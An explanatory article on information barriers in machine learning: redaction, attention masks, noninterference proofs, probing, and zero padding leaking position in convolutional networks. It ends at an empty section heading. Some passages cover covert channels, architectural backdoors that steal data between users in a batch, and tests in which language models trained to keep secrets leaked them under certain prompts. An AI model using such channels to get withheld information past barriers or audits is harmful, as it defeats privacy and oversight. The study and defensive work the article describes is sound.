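# Do architectural information barriers stop models from using withheld information?

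## What an information barrier is and how it can fail

An information barrier is any design feature meant to keep a machine-learning model, or one part of a model, from using a given piece of information. The simplest barrier is deletion. For example, a hospital that does not want its treatment-decision software to treat Black and White patients differently can delete every mention of race from the records before the software reads them.

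In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted every spelling of "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White" from nursing notes about nearly 58,000 patients at a hospital in Boston and another in New York. From the New York notes, they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that revealed race. They then trained models to predict each patient's self-reported race from the remaining text. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUC here is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient; guessing gives 0.5. Forty-two physicians could not tell patients' race from the same redacted notes.

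The clues to race were in ordinary nursing prose. Mentions of sickle cell anaemia, asthma and diabetes suggested that a patient was Black, while mentions of bruising, redness and paleness suggested that a patient was White. Nurses mentioned a husband more often when the patient was White, even among married women. When the researchers also deleted the strongest clues, the model still identified race well above chance. In a simulation, models trained to predict treatment decisions from the redacted notes still reproduced the bias in those decisions.

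### Five kinds of barrier

Designers have five places to put a barrier.

1. They can leave the information out of the input, as with the nursing notes.
2. They can mask a connection. The information enters the system, but one part of the network has no permitted route to it. Language models train this way: the whole text is in memory, and a mask stops each word from reading the words after it.
3. They can force everything through a narrow representation, such as a short list of named concepts, and hope that only the permitted information fits.
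4. They can remove the information from a model that has already learned it.
5. They can exclude it from the training data, so that the model never learns it at all.

Information barriers vary more in purpose than in method. Some are meant to protect privacy, for example by preventing anyone from learning a patient's diagnosis by querying a model. In the hospital, the purpose was fairness. Barriers are also needed for valid tests, because an exam measures little if the model has seen the answers, and a forecasting test measures little if the model has seen the outcomes. Others are meant for containment, which keeps a capable system, or the people using it, away from knowledge that would make the system dangerous.

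### The confinement problem

Computer security faced this problem first. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner. Restricting access to files isn't enough. A program with memory can store the data and hand it over later, or encode it in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. If the system prevents one program from reading a file while another is writing it, a program can signal ones and zeros by opening and closing a file. It can also alternate between heavy computing and idling while an accomplice watches the machine's speed change. This last signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can send a message through any effect that isn't exactly zero, though slowly. He called paths like this, which nobody intended to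 carry information, covert channels.

One rule certainly works: the confined program may call no other program. Lampson thought it quite impractical. The alternative is to list every channel and block each in turn, and he doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking costs too much, he suggested capping the number of bits a channel can carry. (He also proposed "masking", by which he meant letting the customer dictate what goes into the bill and the other channels. It has nothing to do with the masks in neural networks.)

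Lampson worried that a program written by a dishonest owner could leak data. With neural networks, the worry is more often that withheld data will get in, which can happen without anyone being dishonest. Training adjusts the network's numbers to lower its error, so it will tend to strengthen any stray path that carries useful information. "Hidden channel" is the broader term for any path that carries information past a barrier without the designers intending it to.

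Capping the number of bits that can leak does not necessarily keep the harm small. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a capable sender and receiver can use a single bit to convey the most damaging fact available, such as whether someone is likely to default on a loan. Sometimes one bit is enough even without any strategy, as in the nursing notes, where race took two values and the whole secret was therefore at most one bit per patient.

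### Noninterference and mutual information

"The information does not get through" can mean two different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One way to define an information barrier is noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one group of users as noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives a matching test, which runs the machine on a sequence of actions with and without the secret party's actions and compares what the observer sees. Any difference means that information flowed from the secret party to the observer.

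Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, carries the definition over to a neural network $N$. Divide the inputs into public ones, $P$, and secret ones. Noninterference holds if

$$\forall x, x' : \; x_P = x'_P \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(x').$$

Two inputs with the same public parts must produce the same output, whatever their secret parts are. Checking this for a real network requires a proof. Wurm also warns that the condition is all-or-nothing. A network that receives the secret and trains on data in which the secret correlates with anything will fail it, typically by a margin far too small to matter.

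The other meaning is statistical. The mutual information between a secret $Z$ and an output $Y$ is

$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z,y} p(z,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)},$$

the average number of bits by which seeing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. For a yes-or-no secret with even odds it can reach one bit.

Noninterference doesn't imply that the output carries no information about the withheld variable, nor does the reverse hold. Suppose the designers withhold a fair coin $Z$, and the model outputs a permitted input $W$ that matches $Z$ 90% of the time. Changing $Z$ while holding $W$ fixed doesn't change the output, so noninterference holds, yet the output carries about 0.53 bits about $Z$. Now suppose the model instead receives $Z$ and a second, independent fair coin, and outputs whether the two match. Flipping $Z$ while holding the second coin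 fixed always changes the output, so noninterference fails, but the output alone carries zero bits about $Z$.

The redacted notes are an example of the case with $W$. The words stating a patient's race had been removed, but race could still be inferred from the remaining text. Goguen and Meseguer wrote that their approach does not address the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information, whether logical or statistical. A proof of noninterference therefore does not guarantee privacy.

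### Four ways of failing

Sometimes the designers overlook a path that information can take. Lampson's slowing machine is the classic example. In a neural network, the path is usually a routine component that nobody thought of as carrying information. These failures are the easiest to fix once someone has found the path.

A barrier can also reveal information through the pattern of what it withholds. Suppose a hospital blanks out every laboratory result but leaves the dates. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services and whose illness was graded on the scale anaesthetists use. Severely ill patients in class 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients in class 1, so the number of dated blanks would indicate who was seriously ill. Replacing the blanks with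 estimates does not necessarily remove this kind of information. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a separate model estimates the missing values among 39 blood and urine measures before the main model makes its prediction, but the main model still has partial access to the pattern of which tests were ordered.

The hospital's deletion failed because the model could infer race from proxies. A proxy is permitted information that correlates with the withheld information and lets a model infer it. Medical images also contain proxies for race. The designers want the model to have the information that serves as a proxy, so they can't fix this failure by closing an unintended path. Deleting "diabetes" from the notes, for example, would hide a little more about race but make the model worse at caring for people with diabetes.

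Finally, a barrier can come too late, because redacting a document does little if the model has already been trained on the original. Adam and colleagues declined to use Clinical BERT and similar language models specialised for hospital notes because some of them had already been trained on the Boston notes.

### Present, extractable, used

When a barrier leaks, it matters whether the withheld information is only present in the network, can be extracted, or is used by the model. Information is present if the network's internal values have nonzero mutual information with it. It is extractable if some practical method can read it out of those values. The model uses it if removing it would change the output.

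Researchers usually test whether a network's internal values carry some piece of information by training a probe, a small model that tries to read the information from those values. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of a translation model carries information about the input's language. The probe guesses "English" or "French" from that layer's values and is corrected after each guess, until its error levels off. If the information is absent, the error stays high.

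*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe $g$ that takes the internal values $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$ of the original model $f$ and guesses a property $z$. Training $g$ amounts to estimating the mutual information between $f_l(x)$ and $z$. A weak score may mean only that the probe was too simple, and a strong score can also mislead because a flexible probe may memorise its training examples. One control that Belinkov describes is to retrain the probe on randomised labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

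Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information can be extracted, not that the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this difference in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on from BERT's final internal values, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions.

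| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

Probes detect phrase starts and fine-grained parts of speech in BERT almost equally well. Yet erasing phrase starts did not lower BERT's accuracy, while erasing fine-grained parts of speech lowered it by 82 points. The second erasure removed 585 of 768 directions, and removing 585 random directions lowers accuracy by 38 points, so only the other 44 points are due to losing part-of-speech information in particular. BERT may have already used phrase starts in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, so the first result shows only that BERT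 does not use them after the point of erasure.

Models also pick up information that their task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, yet probes recovered it from these models with about 80% accuracy, about as well as from models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. In a separate comparison on the full data, starting from random vectors instead cut probe accuracy for one model from 82% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%.

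More recent work on larger models finds the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, splitting the model's internal values into thousands of features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which a model fails to use information it has. On questions the model had answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer found the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

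Which of the three matters depends on what the barrier is for. A privacy barrier fails as soon as the information is extractable, since anyone with access to the internal values can train a probe to recover it. A barrier meant to ensure fairness or keep a test valid fails when the model uses the information. Containment is harder to judge, because a model may start using information it now ignores after a little more training.

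### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a simple function $\sigma$:

$$y_i^{(\ell)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_j c_{ji}\, y_j^{(\ell-1)} + b_i\Big).$$

Training sets the weights $c$ and the constants $b$. Where a weight is zero, nothing passes directly from unit $j$ to unit $i$.

A convolution is a layer for images in which each unit sees only a small window, often three pixels by three, and every position applies the same weights:

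$$y_p = \sum_{d} w_d\, x_{p+d},$$

where $p$ is a position and $d$ runs over the offsets in the window. At the edge of the image the window hangs over the border. Designers commonly fill the gap with zeros, which is called zero padding, so that the output keeps the size of the input.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They move information between positions by attention. Each token $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Token $i$ then collects a weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, with weights

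$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } j \le i,$$

where $d$ is now the length of the key vectors. This formula is the softmax. The restriction to $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which gives every later token a weight of exactly zero. The remaining weights are positive and add up to one, so a token must spend all its attention somewhere among the permitted positions, even when nothing there is relevant.

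Each position also has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to this vector rather than overwriting it, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

During training, a network processes examples in groups called batches. Normally, it processes each example independently of the others. But some layers rescale their values using the average and spread of the whole batch, so the values computed for one example depend on which other examples are in its batch.

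## Proofs about which inputs can reach an output

A designer can sometimes prove that an information barrier holds. The proof usually rests on a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Suppose a network computes its output $Y$ from the permitted inputs $X$ alone, so that the secret $Z$ can affect $Y$ only by way of $X$. Then

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;X).$$

Processing can lose information about the secret but cannot add any, no matter how large the network is or how long it trains. In the earlier example, the permitted input $W$ held about 0.53 bits of information about the secret coin $Z$, so the output of a network that receives only $W$ can't hold more than that. If the permitted inputs are independent of the secret, so is everything the network computes from them.

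In the inequality, $X$ means all the permitted inputs taken together. Suppose one permitted input is a fair coin and another records whether that coin matches the secret coin. Neither input alone gives any information about the secret coin, but together they reveal it, so a designer who checks the inputs one at a time will miss the leak. The weights also count as an input. If the network trained on records that contain $Z$, then $Z$ may reach $Y$ through the weights, and the bound on $X$ alone no longer applies.

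A designer therefore has to establish both which inputs can reach the output and how much those inputs reveal about the withheld information. The designer can establish only the first from the network's structure.

### Counting paths

Matrix multiplication is enough to determine which inputs can reach which outputs. *MADE* (Germain, Gregor and colleagues, 2015) used it to design a network that estimates the probability of a piece of data. The network predicts each component from the components before it, and the product of those predictions is the probability of the whole. If an output had access to the component it predicts, the network could copy that component, and the product would no longer be a valid probability.

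Their method gives every hidden unit a number $m$. The unit may read input $d$ only if $d \le m$, and output $d'$ may read the unit only if $m < d'$. Write each set of connections as a matrix with a 1 for every permitted connection and a 0 elsewhere. With three inputs, three outputs and two hidden units numbered 1 and 2, the product is

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{outputs read hidden units}}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{hidden units read inputs}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\2&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

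Each entry counts the paths to one output (the row) from one input (the column). Output 3 has two paths from input 1 and one from input 2. No output has a path from its own input or from a later one. This holds for a network of any size, because a path from input $d$ to output $d'$ must pass through a hidden unit whose number $m$ satisfies $d \le m < d'$, and no such $m$ exists when $d' \le d$.

A zero in this matrix proves noninterference for every possible setting of the weights, so neither training nor fine-tuning can break the barrier as long as the connections stay the same. A nonzero entry proves only that a path exists, and the weights along it may still cancel out.

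### Masks across several layers

In a transformer, the attention mask determines which positions can attend to which others. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) treats this mask as a directed graph, in which one token is direct or indirect context for another if a chain of permitted connections links them. *HopFormer* (2026), which applies transformers to graphs, proves that after one layer of masked attention, a token depends only on the tokens in its permitted neighbourhood. Over several layers, information from outside that neighbourhood can still reach the token through intermediate tokens.

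Take three positions that may each read the other two but not themselves. Write a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if position $i$ may read position $j$. Squaring the matrix gives the paths through two layers:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\1&2&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 2s on the diagonal mean that, after two layers, each position's input reaches its own output by two routes. In the second layer, position 1 attends to positions 2 and 3, which both attended to position 1 in the first layer. The example leaves out the residual link, which adds each position's previous vector to the result of attention. With that link, each position's input reaches its own output after a single layer.

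*Fast and Accurate Deep Bidirectional Language Representations for Unsupervised Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents a language model that predicts every word of a sentence from all the other words in one pass. To do the same, BERT has to blank out one word, run, and repeat for each word. The paper points out that hiding each word from itself becomes meaningless once the model has residual links or a second layer. Its model can have both because every layer takes its keys and values from the original word vectors rather than from the output of an earlier layer. Only the queries change from layer to layer, and the first query at each position contains the position but not the word.

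The proof goes layer by layer. The query at position $i$ starts without information from word $i$. The mask excludes word $i$ from the attention average at that position, and the other words' keys and values are computed without it. The next query at position $i$ therefore also lacks information from word $i$, and so does every later one. For a 20-word sentence, the resulting model computed its representations 12.7 times faster than a BERT-style model of the same size. However, attention in every layer can draw only on the other words' raw vectors, not on their processed representations.

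Masks that limit each token to a window of recent text similarly weaken with depth. If every layer lets a token read itself and the three tokens before it, then after ten layers the token can depend on itself and the 30 tokens before it. The mask blocks information from more than three tokens back only in the first layer.

The causal mask does not have this weakness. For three positions, it and its square are

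$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\2&1&0\\3&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every power of $C$ has zeros above the diagonal. A two-layer path from position $j$ to position $i$ must pass through some position $k$ with $j \le k \le i$, which is impossible when $j$ comes after $i$. The same argument applies to longer paths. Residual links add entries only on the diagonal, where $C$ already has them. Attention therefore cannot carry content from future tokens at any depth.

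*Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (Li and Guo, 2026) extends this reasoning to any mask. It includes the residual link in the matrix and records only whether a path exists, not how many there are. The $L$-th power of the matrix gives everything that each position can reach through $L$ layers. The paper proves that adding layers never removes a path and that the matrix stops changing at some depth. A designer can compute that final matrix once to find what each position could learn by attention, whatever the number of layers. For the causal mask, the squared matrix already equals the original.

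### The Batch Isolation Checker

Attention is only one of the operations in a real network, and a leak can occur in any of them. For example, a server often processes requests from several users in one batch to save time, and information could leak between those requests. Each user's output should depend only on that user's input, a property called noninterference.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence called the Batch Isolation Checker. Before anyone deploys the model, the checker tries to prove which users' inputs can reach each output. It works on the model's dataflow graph, which lists every operation and the order in which values pass between them. The checker labels each user's input with its owner and tracks these labels by pairing each array of numbers with a second array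 of the same shape that holds them. Weights get a neutral label because they belong to no user.

The checker then passes the labels through the graph, using a rule for each kind of operation. An operation that changes numbers one at a time leaves their labels unchanged. Adding two numbers merges their labels, and a matrix multiplication or convolution merges the labels of all the numbers that go into each result. Rearranging an array rearranges its labels in the same way. At the end, the checker compares the labels on each user's output with the one label that should be there.

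Tracking every combination of users would take a lot of computing resources, so the checker stores only the lowest and highest labels that could have influenced each number. If a number depends on user 2 alone, its pair is (2, 2). Adding a number from user 5 gives (2, 5), and the mismatch means more than one user is involved. Merging takes the lower of the lowest labels and the higher of the highest, so no later merge can make a mismatched pair match again.

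Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. It proved 361 of them free of leakage between users, found leakage in 269 and reached no verdict on the other 1,050. A verdict requires arrays of known size, an identifiable batch dimension and a rule for every operation in the model. Each check took under 30 minutes, even for the most complex models.

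All the leakage came from dynamic quantization, a routine operation that converts numbers to a cruder format to save memory and time. It sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole array, including other users' values, so one user's extreme value can change how the model rounds everyone else's numbers. Küchler and colleagues think this leak would be hard to exploit, but it still violates noninterference, and nobody introduced it deliberately.

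Each proof covers one fixed input size, so an operator has to check every size in use. The proof holds only if the server sorts requests correctly and the software that turns the graph into running code does so faithfully. It also excludes timing, so if one user's request delays another user's answer, the delay can carry information that the labels don't track, much like Lampson's slowing machine.

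### How hard the exact question is

Both of these methods ignore the values of the weights. Wurm proves that, for ReLU networks, it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a particular trained network, with its actual weights, satisfies noninterference. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Two inputs with the same public part but different outputs are enough to prove a leak, but there is in general no comparably short proof that a network has no leak unless NP and co-NP are the same complexity class, which most computer scientists doubt.

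Wurm's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of $m$ clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Wurm builds a network that takes one number per variable and computes $M$, the number of satisfied clauses. (Inputs other than 0 and 1 never score higher than the true-or-false choice they round to.) The network then outputs

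$$\max(0,\; M-(m-1)),$$

which is 1 if the choice satisfies all $m$ clauses and 0 if it fails any of them. Now declare every input secret. Noninterference then requires the output to be constant, and the output is constant exactly when no choice solves the puzzle. A fast method for deciding noninterference in every ReLU network would therefore be a fast method for every such puzzle, and nobody has one.

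The result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be easy to check. Existing tools can also do much of the checking. A designer can make two copies of the network, give both the same public inputs and each its own secret inputs, and run a program that checks whether two networks are equivalent.

Because trained networks rarely meet the exact condition, Wurm also defines a tolerant version for comparing two groups, such as patients with and without a diagnosis. For every input from one group, some input from the other must give an output within a distance $\delta$, and vice versa. Wurm proves that checking this is no harder than the next level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many alternations of "for every" and "some" they need. He conjectures that it is just as hard, which would put it beyond the reach of current verifiers. Even a certificate would not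 bound mutual information. If both groups can produce the outputs 0 and 1, the distance between their sets of outputs is zero, although one group may produce 1 far more often.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) gives similar results for certifying that no prompt in a given set makes a language model reveal protected text. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, certification is again co-NP-complete. If it chooses words at random, the certificate has to show that no prompt causes a leak with more than some allowed probability. Judging even one prompt may then require counting how many of the possible random choices end in a leak, which moves the problem into a harder class, co-NP$^{\text{PP}}$. No counting is needed if the only randomness is one final draw from a table of probabilities that the model can compute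 efficiently.

Some attention designs are much easier to certify. If the early layers read only short local windows and a single attention head reads the whole text at the end, Feng and Stiller can certify the model in polynomial time. The head's output is a ratio of two sums, and each window contributes separately to both sums, so a program can find the worst prompt piece by piece. If two layers both read the whole text, the problem is co-NP-complete again, even with one head per layer. These results assume idealised models that choose between two output tokens, so they do not yet certify any commercial language model.

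Testing prompts takes less work than certification but can easily miss a leak. Feng and Stiller trained made-up secrets into two Qwen3 language models and also trained the models to refuse to disclose them. They then tested 48 combinations of secret and model version, running the same 4,096 prompts on each. Thirty combinations leaked at least once. An auditor who tried 256 of the prompts at random would, on average, find no leak in 41% of those thirty. If only one prompt leaked, the auditor would need to try 3,892 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

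Trying every prompt also did not establish whether the model would leak when run differently. When Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, 31 combinations leaked instead of 30. Across all 48 combinations, 342 pairs of secret and prompt leaked in one mode but not the other. A guarantee therefore has to specify how the model will run.

Checking the wiring avoids searching through inputs. The check only follows connections, so it is fast even in a large network, but it rejects some networks that are safe. Suppose a network copies the secret into two hidden units and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, so noninterference holds, yet the path matrix shows two paths. A designer who can choose the architecture will usually accept this strictness. Wurm describes the same trade-off for credit and insurance models whose risk score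 must not fall when a risk factor rises. Designing the network so that the score cannot fall replaces a co-NP-complete check with a check of the structure alone.

### What the proofs leave open

A proof about a graph covers only the paths in that graph. Engineers commonly check a language model for leaks from future tokens by inspecting its attention masks. In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this check on eight public models by inserting 192 faults that each let later tokens affect earlier ones. Mask inspection caught none of them, because the faults were in layer outputs and left every mask correct. Two of the models had no attention masks to inspect.

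Kim and colleagues propose a test that runs the model itself on two texts that differ only in the last token, then compares the internal values at every earlier position, layer by layer. In a correct model the difference is exactly zero. The test found all 192 faults and identified the right layer each time.

It also found an accidental leak in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, two released language models that combine attention with state-space layers. These layers carry a running summary of the text forward and process the text in chunks for speed. The masks in both models were correct, but the code that passes information between chunks summed over the wrong axis, so later chunks affected earlier tokens. A two-line fix reduced the leak in Nemotron-H to exactly zero. Leaks like this are hard to notice in training because they make the model's scores look better.

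A clean result from this test is weaker than a proof. The first round of tests used 48-token texts, which were too short to reveal the fault in these two models, whose chunks are 256 and 128 tokens long. Three other models, all from the Falcon-H1 family, scored exactly zero because they had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output for different inputs. Kim and colleagues now accept a clean result only if the test also catches faults deliberately inserted into the same loaded model. A graph can also omit the rule that assigns tokens to different parts of a network, and some of these rules bypass a correct causal mask.

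Even a complete graph gives no protection against proxies. The models that read the redacted nursing notes could still identify race, although a path check would have found nothing wrong. The data-processing inequality permits this because the notes themselves contain information about race. How much they contain depends on the patients and the nurses who wrote about them, and inspecting the network cannot reveal it.

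The inequality also shows how removing proxies can reduce accuracy. A network whose internal values contained no information about race could not accurately identify which patients have sickle cell anaemia, because the disease correlates with race.

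## Probing experiments on zero padding in convolutional networks

A path check traces inputs through a network, so it cannot find a leak of information that was never an input, such as position in an image. A convolutional network does not receive the coordinates of its pixels, and for years researchers commonly assumed that it could not infer them.

The assumption rests on the fact that a convolution applies the same weights at every position. If an object moves ten pixels to the right, the layer's response moves by the same amount and otherwise stays the same. Because of this property, called translation equivariance, each unit seems to receive the contents of its window but not the window's location. Image classifiers usually end in global pooling, which replaces each channel (the grid of values that one filter produces) with its average or maximum over the whole image. The textbook *Introduction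 to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches that global pooling discards position. Designers want position discarded because a photograph of a cat should get the same label wherever the cat is.

### How the border reveals position

The argument is exact only for an image without edges. Take a row of five ones and the filter [1,1,1], which adds each value to its two neighbours. Zero padding puts a 0 beyond each end of the row. Two layers then give

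$$1,1,1,1,1 \;\to\; 2,3,3,3,2 \;\to\; 5,8,9,8,5.$$

After the second layer, each value shows the distance from the nearest end, with 5 at the end, 8 one step in and 9 in the middle. Each further layer carries the border's effect one step inward, so a deep network can spread it across the whole image. If the padding had copied the neighbouring 1s instead, every value would be 3 after the first layer and 9 after the second.

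The filter [1,1,1] is symmetric, so its output does not distinguish left from right. The filter [1,1,0], which adds each value to its left neighbour only, does:

$$1,1,1,1,1 \;\to\; 1,2,2,2,2 \;\to\; 1,3,4,4,4 \;\to\; 1,4,7,8,8 \;\to\; 1,5,11,15,16.$$

After four layers, every position has its own value. In a photograph, this pattern mixes with the image content, so only an experiment can show whether position can still be extracted.

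### Reading position from frozen networks

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, ran that experiment on VGG16 and ResNet-152, two networks trained to name the object in a photograph. They froze both networks, took internal values from five depths and trained a small read-out network to turn them into a picture that brightens steadily from left to right. The target picture was the same for every photograph, regardless of its content. The read-out was a single convolution without padding, so it added no border signal of its own.

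The score is a rank correlation. It is 1 if the read-out puts all the pixels in the right order of brightness and about 0 if the order is random.

| Test images | Read-out alone | With VGG16 | With ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 0.012 | 0.742 | 0.933 |
| Plain black | 0.000 | 0.751 | 0.987 |
| Plain white | 0.000 | 0.873 | 0.994 |
| Random noise | 0.001 | 0.591 | 0.973 |

The plain images are the best evidence because they contain no sky or ground from which to guess position. Even a black image works, because the network adds constants to its internal values. After the first layer, these values are no longer zero, so they differ from the zeros in the padding.

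Position was easier to extract from deeper layers, as expected from the row of ones. The read-out scored 0.101 using only the first block of VGG16, 0.472 using only the third and 0.657 using only the fifth. Training on a task where location matters also raised the score. Using all five blocks, the read-out scored 0.982 on a VGG16 trained to label every pixel of a photograph and 0.742 on the one trained to name objects.

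To find the source, Islam and colleagues removed the padding from the trained VGG16, and the score fell from 0.742 to 0.381. Adding one ring of zeros to the read-out alone raised its score from 0.012 to 0.274. Both results suggest that padding is the source, but the first is rough evidence because the network's weights had adapted to padding during training.

### Retraining without padding

A network does not necessarily use all the information that can be extracted from it, so Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch, with and without padding, on two tasks in which location should help. In saliency detection, where the network marks the parts of an image that stand out to a viewer, removing the padding lowered the score on one test set from 0.78 to 0.36 (1 is perfect), and scores on two other test sets fell similarly. In segmentation, where the network assigns every pixel to a class,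 removing the padding lowered the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 23.1% to 12.3%.

The drops in performance after removing padding were attributed to lost position information, but removing padding also shrinks the output of every layer. Murase, Suganuma and Okatani pointed out in *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?* (2020) that the final grid of VGG16 shrinks from 7×7 cells to a single cell. A network will do badly at outlining objects from one cell whether or not position matters.

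In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of removing zero padding. They pasted a small photograph into one cell of a 7×7 grid on a plain background and trained a smaller VGG network to segment it. On a black background, the network scored 64.1% with zero padding and 9.2% without. The unpadded network scored 61.9% when its final feature map was stretched back to its original size, so nearly all the damage had come from lost resolution. On a white background, the three scores were 58.6%, 9.6% and 49.2%, which left the stretched, unpadded network about nine points behind the padded one. Some of that gap may be due to position information, but unpadded filters also cover the edges of an image poorly. The gap is smaller on black because the background surrounds the photograph with zeros, much as padding would.

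Replacing the zeros in the border with other values keeps every layer the same size, unlike removing the border. Reflection padding does this by mirroring the pixels next to the edge. Islam and colleagues trained DeepLabv3, a strong segmentation network, on street scenes and found that switching from zeros to reflection lowered the score only from 74.0% to 73.9% overall, and from 72.6% to 71.9% in the outermost 5% of the image. Reflection did better than zeros at recognising textures, where location is little help. On one texture dataset, a ResNet-50 scored 85.0% with reflection and 81.7% with zeros.

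Murase and colleagues made the same replacement in a U-Net, a standard network for medical images, which they trained to outline organs in chest X-rays and heart scans. On clean images the two kinds of padding gave the same accuracy, even though organs are in roughly the same place in every patient, which should make position useful. Supplying the coordinates directly, as two extra input channels, also changed little (the overlap score on the X-rays went from 0.967 to 0.965), so the pixels apparently contained enough information for the task.

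The network did rely somewhat on position when the pixels were less informative. On X-rays with added noise, the version with reflection padding did worse than the one with zero padding, and supplying coordinates closed the gap. Position also helped a much weaker network with only four layers, which scored just above 0.5 on clean X-rays without coordinates and about 0.9 with them.

### Networks that exploit location

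Kayhan and van Gemert, in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), trained networks on tasks where location was a useful clue. A ResNet-18 learned to tell where a patch was even when it lay 128 pixels from the border. One convolution followed by global max pooling was enough to tell top left from bottom right.

An example with one-row inputs shows how such a small network can do this. The filter [0,0,1] copies each position's right neighbour. With zero padding, it turns 1,0,0,0 into 0,0,0,0 and 0,0,0,1 into 0,0,1,0, so the maximum output is 0 for the first row and 1 for the second. The filter never copies the 1 at the left end because it is not the right neighbour of any position.

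Removing the padding does not help, because the outputs become 0,0 and 0,1, whose maxima still differ. Kayhan and van Gemert instead proposed full convolution, which adds enough padding for every weight in the filter to pass over every pixel. An extra output beyond the left end then picks up the 1, so both maxima are 1.

One experiment tested whether networks rely on location by training them to classify images by which of two squares, one red and one green, was on the left. In training, both squares were always in the top half of the image for one answer and in the bottom half for the other. At test time, these positions were swapped, so a network that relied on location would be wrong nearly every time, while one that ignored it would still be correct. Networks without padding relied on location most.

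Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *How Am I Supposed to Pad?*, repeated the test and found a flaw. The background was black, so the zero padding blended into it. On black, full convolution with zero padding scored 89% after the swap, against 3% for an unpadded network. On grey, full convolution scored only 5% with zero padding but 95% when the padding repeated the edge pixels, so the remedy depends on padding that resembles the image.

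Lin and colleagues also slid both squares from the top of the image to the bottom, which should never change the answer. The most consistent network still changed its answer in 18% of these sequences, and unpadded networks did so in more than 80%.

### Comparing types of padding

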